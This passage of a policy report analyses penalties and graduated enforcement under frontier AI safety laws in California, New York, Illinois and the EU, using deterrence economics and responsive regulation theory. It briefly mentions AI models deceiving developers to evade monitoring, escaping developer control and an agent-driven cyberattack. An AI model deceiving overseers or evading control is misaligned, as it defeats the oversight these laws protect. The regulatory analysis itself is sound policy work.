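# Graduated enforcement of AI safety rules when violations are hard to detect

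## The rules, their penalties and the violations that stay hidden

In graduated enforcement, an authority tries to make companies or people obey a rule with mild measures first, such as a conversation or a small fine, and moves to harsher ones if violations continue or cooperation fails. Lawmakers have recently begun to apply it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three American states and the European Union now have laws on the safety of these models, and under most of the four, either the fine or the authority's powers can increase in steps. But much of what a developer could do wrong happens on its own computers and in its own meetings, and an authority can't escalate its response to a violation it never learns of.

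California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has bound providers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

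### Who must do what

The three state laws follow the same template, often with the same wording. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision;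 or by evading the control of its developer or user.

Each state law centres on a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply, meaning any technical or organisational measures to stop a model from causing harm or being misused. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists ten topics for the framework, including the capability thresholds that count as dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of the company's own internal use. A large developer must write, publish and comply with the framework. It may change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

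No state dictates how strict the framework has to be. In *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. In effect, the developer writes the rule that the state enforces against it. A vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, so a cautious legal department has a reason to prefer it.

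Besides its framework, a large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large one may not make such a statement about its compliance with its own framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

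Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". This is a form of self-reporting, in which a developer tells the authority about its own violation or incident before the authority finds it. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in the other two states, but only 24 hours in all three when someone's life is in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

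The EU's duties overlap with these. Providers of models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. The Commission can also demand documents and access to the model, and refusing is itself an offence.

### What a violation costs

SB 53's penalty clause, which Public.Law reproduces as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. It covers a missing or deficient document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident and a failure to follow the framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The cap doesn't rise for repeat violations, though the penalties add up if a court finds several.

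New York and Illinois add a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), on Public.Law, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Again, the amount depends on severity, and only the Attorney General can seek it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two figures. Its duty to have and follow a framework begins only on 1 January 2028, so nobody can violate it during 2027. The same is true of its annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. Both clauses leave open when a violation counts as a later one. A court might require an earlier judgment, or it might accept two breaches in a single lawsuit. Either way, the higher maximum applies only once the state has established a first violation.

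Both states also have a smaller penalty that grows with the length of a violation instead of the number of violations. Large developers must file a disclosure statement that identifies their owners and contact persons. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a developer that operates a frontier model in the state without one, or that leaves false information in it uncorrected, owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 after a year. Illinois has copied the amount. The filing resembles a licence because no large developer may operate a frontier model without it, but the provision contains no power to revoke it as punishment for unsafe conduct.

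The main penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but those clauses set no penalty for failing to do so. Attorneys general keep their powers under other laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, brought against OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents in July 2026, cites unfair-competition and nuisance law in its caption, not SB 53.

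*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The powers are "designed to escalate in sequence", and all are backed by a fine.

The lowest of the three is a request for documents and information, under *Article 91* in the European Commission's text. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, with access that can extend to source code. The AI Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Above that, *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that the provider comply with its obligations, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

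The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before any of these steps. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Wilson Sonsini reports that the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail to resolve its concerns.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural rules for these powers, sets out how deep an evaluation may go. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators are doing.

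The sequence is looser than Christoph's phrase suggests. Article 93 allows an order to mitigate a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but it sets no such condition for restricting or recalling a model. In urgent cases, the procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it makes a prima facie finding of infringement. These rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

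The EU's fine has a single ceiling, which does not rise for repeat violations. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, sets it at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and allows a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must hear the provider before imposing a fine, weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and take into account any commitments the provider has made.

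The official text of Article 101 sets the same 3 percent ceiling for substantive infringements and for failing to supply documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that withhold information or refuse access for an evaluation. A later amendment does not explain the difference, because the European Commission's consolidated version of July 2026 marks amended passages and Article 101 has no such mark. Under the lower maximum, a provider could have hidden a serious infringement by withholding information and risked a fine of at most 1 percent of turnover instead of 3 percent.

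| Law | Start | Maximum penalty | What rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | The fine |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 1 January 2028 | The same amounts as New York | The fine |
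| EU, AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The intrusiveness of the measure |

The fines differ widely in size. A large frontier developer has by definition more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest such company, and $3 million, New York's ceiling for a repeat violation, is less than 0.6 percent. The EU's 3 percent exceeds its €15 million floor once turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion, about 3,000 times New York's ceiling.

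### How the penalties shrank

The maximum state penalties were once ten times larger. An earlier analysis of California's SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed a civil penalty without specifying its size. A later version of the bill set a maximum of $10 million, which the legislature had cut to $1 million by September 2025. In New York, the legislature passed a maximum of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended law of March 2026 lowered the maximums to $1 million and $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) called the remaining stakes "modest" and reported that the governor had pushed the penalties down substantially.

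Lawmakers cut New York's maximum fines by 90 percent but kept the fine for later violations at three times the fine for a first. The sponsors could therefore still present the higher fine for repeat violations as an achievement. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists that $3 million fine among the protections that go beyond California's. For a first violation, though, the maximum fine is now the same in both states.

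The same negotiations also removed provisions unrelated to the size of the fine. California dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. New York also dropped an annual audit and a ban on deploying any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the loss of that ban perhaps the most significant change, because it left a law about transparency and reporting with no direct restriction on deployment. The ban was also the closest provision in either bill to the EU's power to withdraw a model. In 2026 Illinois adopted an audit requirement but kept the reduced fines. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the requirement as the first of its kind in the United States.

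### Visible, hidden and disputable violations

How much these penalty ceilings matter depends on which violations an authority can see and prove. Some violations are visible from outside the company. If a developer releases a new model without publishing a transparency report, anyone with a web browser can establish the violation that day, and journalists and rival companies have reasons to look. A missing disclosure statement is also visible, because New York and Illinois will publish lists of the developers that have filed.

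Suppose a developer tests a model for its ability to help with biological weapons, gets an alarming result, and leaves that test out of the summary in its transparency report. To an outside reader, the report looks the same as if the test had never happened. This is a violation, because the developer has published a deficient and probably misleading document, but the evidence is in test logs, internal messages and staff memories. A safeguard that a team quietly switches off for internal use leaves the same sort of evidence. These are hidden violations, which only an inspection or an insider will reveal.

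Even with full access, an inspector and a developer may disagree about whether a rule was broken. A framework might promise "robust" filters against requests for help with weapons, and the filters might stop 97 of every 100 attacks in the company's own tests. An inspector who has read every log may accept that figure but disagree with the engineers about whether it counts as robust, which makes this a disputable violation. The statutes also set conditions that can be disputed. A false statement must be *materially* false, and a developer that made it reasonably and in good faith is not liable. The EU's fines require intent or negligence.

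A single duty can produce more than one of these problems. One example is the duty to report an incident in which a model deceives its developer. At first only the developer is in a position to notice the deception, so a failure to report it is a hidden violation. If the deception becomes known anyway, the company can still argue that it did not demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which makes the violation disputable. The deadlines add to the problem because they depend on what the developer knows. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois run, at the latest, from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A company that monitors its models less will learn of fewer incidents, and the deadline does not start to run for the ones it misses.

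All three states let a developer redact parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted original for five years. Readers can see that something is missing, but they cannot tell whether it is a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

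The four laws are not equally equipped to detect violations. The state laws mostly require developers to write documents, and none requires a developer to let the state run its own tests on a model. Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission investigate beyond the documents, and Article 101 lets it fine companies that refuse access. Those powers are aimed at hidden violations, though the Commission still needs some reason to choose one company and one model over another. They help less with disputable violations, because more access yields more facts but the disagreement is over whether those facts amount to a violation.

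### Detection probability and expected penalty

The detection probability and the expected penalty make these differences easier to handle. The detection probability is the chance that an authority notices and proves a violation within a stated period. This report usually writes it as *q* when the period is a year. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the probability that the authority imposes it.

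In a hypothetical case where *q* is 0.1, a violation has a one in ten chance of being discovered and proven in court during the year. The expected penalty for a first violation in any of the three states is then at most 0.1 × $1 million, or $100,000. For a later violation in New York or Illinois, it is at most $300,000. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion faces an EU ceiling of €300 million, so its expected penalty is at most €30 million. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the authority obtains the full amount every time.

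Because detection requires both noticing and proving, *q* is itself a product:

*q* = (chance that the authority notices) × (chance that it proves the violation, once noticed)

For a missing transparency report, the chance of noticing the violation and the chance of then proving it are both close to one. A hidden violation is harder to notice. If an authority has a 5 percent chance of noticing an omitted test result and an 80 percent chance of then proving the omission, *q* is 0.04. It is also 0.04 for a disputable violation, such as an arguably weak safeguard, if the authority has a 50 percent chance of noticing it but only an 8 percent chance of then persuading a court. The two developers therefore face the same expected penalty. More inspectors would help with the omitted test but do little about the weak safeguard, for which the authority would gain more from a framework with numerical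 requirements.

An authority that misses a violation this year may still find it next year. If the chance of detection each year, *q*, stays the same and is independent of the other years, the probability of detection within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The EU's procedural rules give the European Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the violation or, if it continues, from the day it stops. Each investigative step, such as a request for documents, restarts the count, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends before the Court of Justice. Over five years, a *q* of 0.1 gives a 41 percent chance of detection, and a *q* of 0.02 gives a little under 10 percent. Both figures are probably too high for a violation that has already ended, because logs disappear and staff move on.

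## The case for deterrence: make violations cost more than they gain

Whether an expected penalty of $100,000 discourages a violation depends on how much the violation earns. Deterrence theorists hold that a company will obey a rule if breaking it costs more than it brings in, and that an authority that catches few violators can compensate by fining those few more heavily. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in the eighteenth century that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be".

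Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article first published in 1968, turned this into an economic model. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. Offenders may therefore have the same basic motivation as other people and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose. Becker then asked how much enforcement a society should pay for. Police, inspectors and courts cost money, whereas a fine mostly moves money from the offender to the public. If an authority halves its chance of catching offenders and doubles the fine, the expected penalty stays the same and the authority saves money on inspection. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning favours very rare inspections and very large fines.

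Raising fines is attractive when violations are hidden. Finding an omitted test result inside a frontier developer would take an inspector with rare skills and deep access, but a legislature can raise a fine just by changing a number. Deterrence also protects careful companies. A company that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors that don't, as Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the findings of the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies. If penalties take away the profit from cutting corners, the careful company is no longer at a disadvantage.

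### When compliance pays

Let *g* be the gain from a violation, *F* the penalty and *q* the detection probability. The violator keeps *g* either way and pays *F* with probability *q*, so on average it ends up *g* − *qF* better off than if it had complied. A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about this average and not about how widely the outcomes vary, complies only if

*qF* ≥ *g*, or equivalently *F* ≥ *g*/*q*.

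*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the field, gives the same condition from the violator's side. The penalty must be at least 20 times the gain if the probability of detection is 5 percent, and at least 100 times the gain if it is 1 percent.

A legislature could instead base the penalty on the harm, *h*. If *F* = *h*/*q*, the expected penalty is *q* × *h*/*q* = *h*, so the company bears, on average, the full harm it causes. It then breaks the rule only when it gains more than everyone else loses, which Polinsky and Shavell treat as ideal. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubted that society values the gains from most offences. Someone who shares that doubt, and thinks that no developer should profit from hiding a dangerous test result, would set the penalty at the larger of *g*/*q* and *h*/*q*.

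Economists soon applied the model to tax, where the authority also depends heavily on what people report about themselves. Rablen describes these tax models as little more than a specific application of Becker's analysis. In Allingham and Sandmo's 1972 model, a taxpayer decides how much income to hide. Each hidden dollar saves tax at the rate *t* if the authority misses it, but is charged at a higher penalty rate, *θ*, if the authority finds it. Sandmo explains in *An Evasive Topic* that the taxpayer hides some income whenever *t* > *pθ*, where *p* is the probability of detection.

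This condition has the same form as *g* > *qF*, but it holds even for a risk-averse taxpayer. Hiding the first dollar is such a small gamble that only the average outcome matters, and risk aversion then limits how many more dollars the taxpayer hides. A developer deciding how many tests to skip is in much the same position. But releasing a model a week early is all-or-nothing, so a risk-averse developer might not do it even if the penalty were somewhat below *g*/*q*. The tax model also implies that if the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, everyone with less than a 50 percent chance of detection should hide something, but many observers doubt that evasion is so common.

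Allingham and Sandmo's model of tax evasion based the penalty on the income hidden. They found that a higher tax rate might raise or lower evasion, assuming that people tolerate more risk as they get richer. In 1974 Yitzhaki based the penalty on the tax evaded instead, and a higher tax rate then lowered evasion, which many critics found counterintuitive (Balassone and Jones 1998). Because this penalty grows in proportion to the gain, a higher tax rate makes evasion no more attractive as a bet, but it leaves the taxpayer poorer and so less willing to take risks.

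Yitzhaki's change also suggests setting fines as a multiple of the gain. If the penalty is *m* times the gain, the condition *qmg* ≥ *g* reduces to *m* ≥ 1/*q*, so the required multiple doesn't depend on the size of the gain. An authority that catches one violator in 20 could charge 20 times the gain, whether that gain was $10,000 or $10 million. None of the four AI laws bases its maximum fine on the gain.

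### A week's head start

Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching an annual rate of $20 billion in the spring of 2026, according to Gallagher. Suppose that a developer of that size releases a model one week early by skipping a test that its framework promises, and gains 1 percent of a week's revenue. A week's revenue is about $385 million ($20 billion ÷ 52), so the gain is about $3.85 million. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, the penalty must be at least about $77 million ($3.85 million ÷ 0.05) to offset that gain.

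California's $1 million cap gives an expected penalty of $50,000, which a company of this size takes in every 80 seconds. Even certain detection would not deter the company, because the gain exceeds both this cap and the $3 million that New York and Illinois allow for later violations. A California court would have to find 77 separate violations in the one early release to reach the necessary penalty. A fine of 3 percent of revenue, the EU's ceiling, would be $600 million. The expected penalty would then be $30 million, almost eight times the gain, and a detection probability of 0.64 percent would be enough to deter.

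The gain in this example is a fixed share of revenue, so the necessary penalty is about 0.38 percent of a year's revenue for a company of any size.

| Annual revenue | Gain from releasing a week early | Penalty needed | Expected penalty, $1 million cap | Expected penalty, 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $96,000 | $1.9 million | $50,000 | $750,000 |
| $20 billion | $3.85 million | $77 million | $50,000 | $30 million |
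| $100 billion | $19.2 million | $385 million | $50,000 | $150 million |

The $1 million cap is too low to deter even a company at the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold. A $3 million fine, with an expected penalty of $150,000, would deter that company but not larger ones.

The 1 percent and the 5 percent are both guesses, and the EU's ceiling looks high enough only if they are roughly right. If the head start lasted four weeks and was worth 10 percent of revenue over that time, the $20 billion company would gain about $154 million, and the penalty would have to be about $3.1 billion, five times the EU ceiling. But if the authority has a 5 percent chance of catching the violation in each of five years, the overall chance is 23 percent, and the penalty in the original example would have to be only $17 million. California's cap is too low in both cases.

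### What a violator loses besides the fine

Gallagher writes that SB 53's maximum penalty "does little to deter" when OpenAI is valued at $730 billion. But deterrence depends on what a company gains from a violation, and a $1 million fine could deter even the largest company if the gain were almost nothing. Gallagher has more direct evidence about the gain. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since the opposite finding would have required a costly slowdown. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

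Fines are also criticized as too low outside AI. Polinsky and Shavell observed in 2005 that fines for corporate violations of health and safety rules were often tiny compared with the company's assets. They cited a 1989 estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33 percent of the harm done, and concluded that society should probably deter more in many areas. Before any of the four AI laws existed, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that self-regulation would probably be insufficient without government intervention, such as an authority able to identify and punish violations, or a licensing system.

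A defender of the low caps can reply that a company loses more than the fine when its violation is discovered. Customers may leave, victims may sue, and a court may issue an injunction that stops the company from doing something profitable. In its complaint against OpenAI over the July 2026 cyberattack, California asks for an injunction as well as civil penalties. Polinsky and Shavell note that the 33 percent estimate also left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. If *R* stands for all these other losses, the condition for compliance becomes *q*(*F* + *R*) ≥ *g*.

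In the $20 billion example, a $1 million fine is enough if *R* is at least $76 million. That is less than a day and a half of revenue, so a modest loss of customers would be enough. If each week of delay costs the developer the same $3.85 million that it gained by releasing early, an injunction would have to hold back a later model for about 20 weeks.

This reply is plausible for violations that become public. For hidden ones, *R* has the same weakness as the fine, because customers can't punish a violation they never hear about. Sandmo distinguishes the stigma of discovery, which a tax evader suffers only if the authority finds out, from a bad conscience, which comes from the evasion itself. Lost customers are like stigma, but they have an advantage over a fine because a leaked document may drive customers away even if it would not convince a court. If the chance of such a leak were 10 percent,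 other losses of about $38 million would be enough in the example. But customers who want the strongest available model may not much mind that it was released a week early.

### Why penalties cannot rise without limit

A company cannot lose more than it has, so if a $77 million fine is enough to deter, a legislature cannot necessarily raise it to $77 billion and dismiss most of its inspectors. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls people and firms "judgment proof" if they cannot pay in full what a court says they owe. If releasing a poorly tested model carries a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 billion, the expected harm is $100 million. A company with $20 billion in assets that pays only after a catastrophe expects to lose $20 million, a fifth of the expected harm, however large the judgment against it.

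Deterrence theorists would therefore penalise the dangerous act without waiting for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10 percent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. The owner might be unable to pay $10 million after a spill but able to pay $1 million for using the tank. For the poorly tested model, the equivalent penalty is $100 million if detection is certain, and $2 billion if the detection probability is 5 percent. The company could pay $2 billion, though that is more than three times the EU ceiling for a company with $20 billion in revenue. However, it is hard to know whether the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

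Another answer is compulsory insurance, so that someone can pay for the harm. But according to Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, insurance requirements improve incentives when insurers can observe how much care a company takes, and weaken them when insurers cannot. An insurer would have as much trouble as an inspector noticing that a team had quietly switched off a safeguard. Polinsky and Shavell also point to imprisonment, which can deter people who have too few assets to pay a large enough fine. A law could threaten a company's managers with imprisonment, but the main penalty clauses in the four AI laws provide only for fines.

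Setting the maximum penalty for every violation also removes any reason to choose the lesser one. Stigler observed that a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars "had just as well take $5,000". Suppose an AI developer would gain $5 million by leaving a test result out of a report, or $6.5 million in total by also switching off a safeguard. If the penalty is $80 million in both cases and the detection probability is 5 percent, the expected penalty is $4 million either way. The developer comes out $1 million ahead with the omission alone and $2.5 million ahead with both, so it does both. If the legislature cuts the penalty for the omission to $40 million, the omission alone leaves the developer $3 million ahead and becomes the better choice.

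Stigler's remedy is to make expected penalties rise with the gain from the violation. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that this may leave the penalty for the lesser violation too low to deter it. A second developer that would gain $3 million from the omission would have complied when the expected penalty was $4 million, but will not now that it is $2 million. An authority can partly avoid this problem by investigating serious violations harder, which raises their expected penalty without lowering the expected penalty for lesser ones.

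High penalties also give companies more reason to hide violations, a point for which Polinsky and Shavell cite a 1990 article by Malik. Suppose the $20 billion company could reduce the detection probability from 5 to 2 percent by spending $500,000 on hiding its early release, for instance by keeping discussions out of writing. If the fine were $1 million, this would save an expected $30,000, too little to justify the expense, but if the fine were $77 million, it would save $2.3 million. The violation would then cost the company about $2 million in total, including the concealment, and would be profitable again.

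Raising the fine to $170 million would restore deterrence unless the company found still better ways to hide. Punishing the concealment itself may work better. The EU, for example, fines companies for giving misleading answers or refusing access. Such fines help only if the authority has some chance of discovering the concealment.

Companies can also choose violations that are hard to detect. Raskolnikov, in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, argues that when different kinds of tax evasion carry the same penalty, many taxpayers choose the kind that the government is least likely to detect. California has the same $1 million cap for failing to publish a transparency report and for publishing one that omits an alarming test. If regulators are almost certain to notice a missing report but have a 4% chance of detecting the omission, the expected penalties at the cap are about $1 million and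 $40,000. A developer that wants to hide a test result therefore has a reason to publish an incomplete report rather than none. Raskolnikov proposes a "self-adjusting" penalty for tax evasion, and for AI a legislature could at least set a higher maximum for violations that are harder to detect.

Courts may also hesitate to impose a very large penalty. *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (Andreoni, 1991) shows that if courts convict only when they have no reasonable doubt, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises, and maximum penalties for every offence may even encourage crime. If a $77 million fine reduces the share of cases in which a court accepts the state's evidence from 80 to 40 percent, the detection probability in the example drops from 5 to 2.5 percent, and the expected penalty falls to $1.9 million, half the gain.

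That is still 38 times the expected penalty under a $1 million cap. A higher fine deters less than a lower one only if the chance of conviction falls by a larger factor than the fine rises, and a 77-fold fall seems unlikely for a fine that amounts to 0.4 percent of the company's annual revenue. The state AI penalties are also civil, and civil courts generally require less proof than criminal ones. Andreoni concludes that fines should rise with the severity of the offence, as Stigler's argument also requires.

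Wrongful penalties are a further problem, especially for disputable violations such as an arguably weak safeguard. Polinsky and Shavell show that penalising innocent parties weakens deterrence, because deterrence depends on the difference between the expected penalties for violating and for complying. If an authority investigates half of all developers, fails to prove 40 percent of real violations and wrongly penalises 20 percent of the compliant companies it investigates, a violator has a 30 percent chance of a fine and a compliant company has a 10 percent chance. Only the 20-percentage-point difference gives a company a reason to comply. With a $77 million fine, a compliant developer would expect to lose $7.7 million, and might delay a useful model or take wasteful precautions to avoid that loss. Clearer rules would reduce both kinds of error.

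Higher fines also give developers a stronger reason to keep their frameworks vague. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding measures for them. Deterrence theorists can answer that someone other than the developer should set a minimum standard, and Anderljung and colleagues proposed a standard-setting process as one of the building blocks of regulation. Without a minimum standard, even a $77 million fine would not stop the early release in the example if the developer had never promised to run the test.

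## The case for graduated enforcement: persuade first, escalate when that fails

An authority cannot use fines to make a developer promise a test that the law does not require. If it wants a stricter framework, it has to persuade the developer to write one, and it needs a way to respond if the developer agrees but changes nothing. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposed combining persuasion with punishment. The authority persuades first, gets tougher if the developer keeps violating the rule, and becomes lenient again once the developer complies.

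They had several reasons for starting with persuasion. It takes few resources, whereas a mining inspectorate that punishes at every opportunity "will spend more time in court than in mines". Companies that are punished often also learn to look for loopholes, which governments then try to close with ever more specific rules. Where technology changes quickly, as in AI, detailed rules fall behind, and the authority has to rely on persuasion for whatever they don't cover.

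Mild inspectors may also learn more. Braithwaite often saw managers in coal mines and nursing homes take an inspector aside, complain that head office had refused to pay for some safety measure, and point out the files that proved it. Inspectors who behaved like tough law enforcers got little information. This matters for hidden violations, which may come out only if an employee talks. But an authority that never punished anyone would lose the informants who talk because they fear punishment themselves.

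### The pyramid and its rungs

Ayres and Braithwaite drew their sequence as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. In their example, the regulator first tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then brings a criminal prosecution. If the company still resists, the regulator shuts its plant or suspends its licence, and finally revokes the licence. These steps might suit the regulation of nursing homes or pollution but not banking, and Ayres and Braithwaite cared more about the pyramid's shape than about the particular steps.

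An authority needs intermediate penalties because it can rarely use a drastic one. If its only power is to take a television station off the air, the station knows it won't do so over a minor violation, so the threat has little force. An authority that can impose only small fines has no adequate response to a serious violation. Rising penalties also discourage stalling by making delay more expensive. Without them, a company that expects to negotiate may sensibly put off complying, since delay saves money and may win concessions.

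The EU has something on most of these rungs, while the American states have little besides the fine.

| Rung in the 1992 example | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Informal talks; structured dialogue | No formal step |
| Warning letter | Request for information, then evaluation of the model | No formal step |
| (No equivalent) | Binding commitments; orders to comply or to reduce a risk | None |
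| Civil fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million; up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois |
| Criminal prosecution | None in the main penalty clause | None in the main penalty clauses |
| Temporary shutdown | Restriction of a model; interim measures | None |
| Loss of licence | Withdrawal or recall of a model | None |

The match with the EU's measures is loose. A request for information is milder in tone than a warning, but the provider has to answer it. Christoph points out that binding commitments closely resemble a procedure in EU competition law in which a company offers remedies and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement. Withdrawing a model from the market is less severe than revoking a licence, because the company can still sell its other models.

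A state attorney general can always write a letter or settle a case, and can seek an injunction under other laws, as California has done against OpenAI. But the three AI laws don't provide a milder power to inspect a company or a harsher one to use when a fine fails. The $1 million cap on fines is about 26 minutes of revenue for the $20 billion company in the earlier example. Ayres and Braithwaite criticised the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, for this kind of enforcement, arguing that its "flea-bite fines" destroyed cooperation without bringing the benefits of real toughness.

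They drew a second pyramid for whole industries. It begins with self-regulation and ends with detailed government rules and automatic punishment. "Enforced self-regulation" is in between. Each company writes its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the authority steps in if the company fails to enforce them. The state AI laws come close to this, since each developer writes the framework that the state enforces. But the laws leave out ratification, the step at which an official could send back a vague framework.

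### Why a company would cooperate

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, used game theory to show when a profit-seeking company would not exploit a mild authority. The example is a factory that pollutes the air. Each year it either complies with the purpose of the rules or evades them, and the authority is either flexible or strict. Of the four possible outcomes, Scholz based the fully cooperative one and the fully hostile one loosely on two real disputes in California, and made up the other two.

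| | Flexible authority | Strict authority |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | Costs it $2 million; removes 100 tons of pollution | Costs it $4 million; removes 125 tons |
| Company evades | Costs it $1 million; removes 50 tons | Costs it $3 million; removes 75 tons |

In a single encounter, the company saves $1 million by evading and the authority removes 25 more tons by being strict, no matter what the other does. The company therefore ends up paying $3 million and the authority removes 75 tons, although both would prefer that the company pay $2 million and the authority remove 100 tons. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off.

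If the game repeats, the authority can play "tit for tat". It is flexible at first, strict in the year after an evasion, and flexible again after a year of compliance. A company that evades once and then complies saves $1 million in the first year but pays $4 million instead of $2 million in the next. Suppose a dollar received or paid next year is worth *w* dollars to the company today. Evading once is profitable only if 1 > 2*w*, or *w* < 0.5. Above 0.5, no other pattern of evasion beats steady compliance either. Scholz estimated *w* at about 0.8 for an average industrial company, so most companies should cooperate.

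The punishment in this game is mainly the loss of flexible treatment, and a large fine is not required. In the earlier example, a developer gained $3.85 million by releasing a model a week early. If the authority always found out within a year, strict treatment would have to cost the developer at least $4.8 million ($3.85 million ÷ 0.8) the following year. An evaluation that delayed the developer's next model by nine days would be enough. The European Commission has powers that could cause such a delay, but the three state laws provide no supervision that a state could intensify.

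### A severe sanction that stays in reserve

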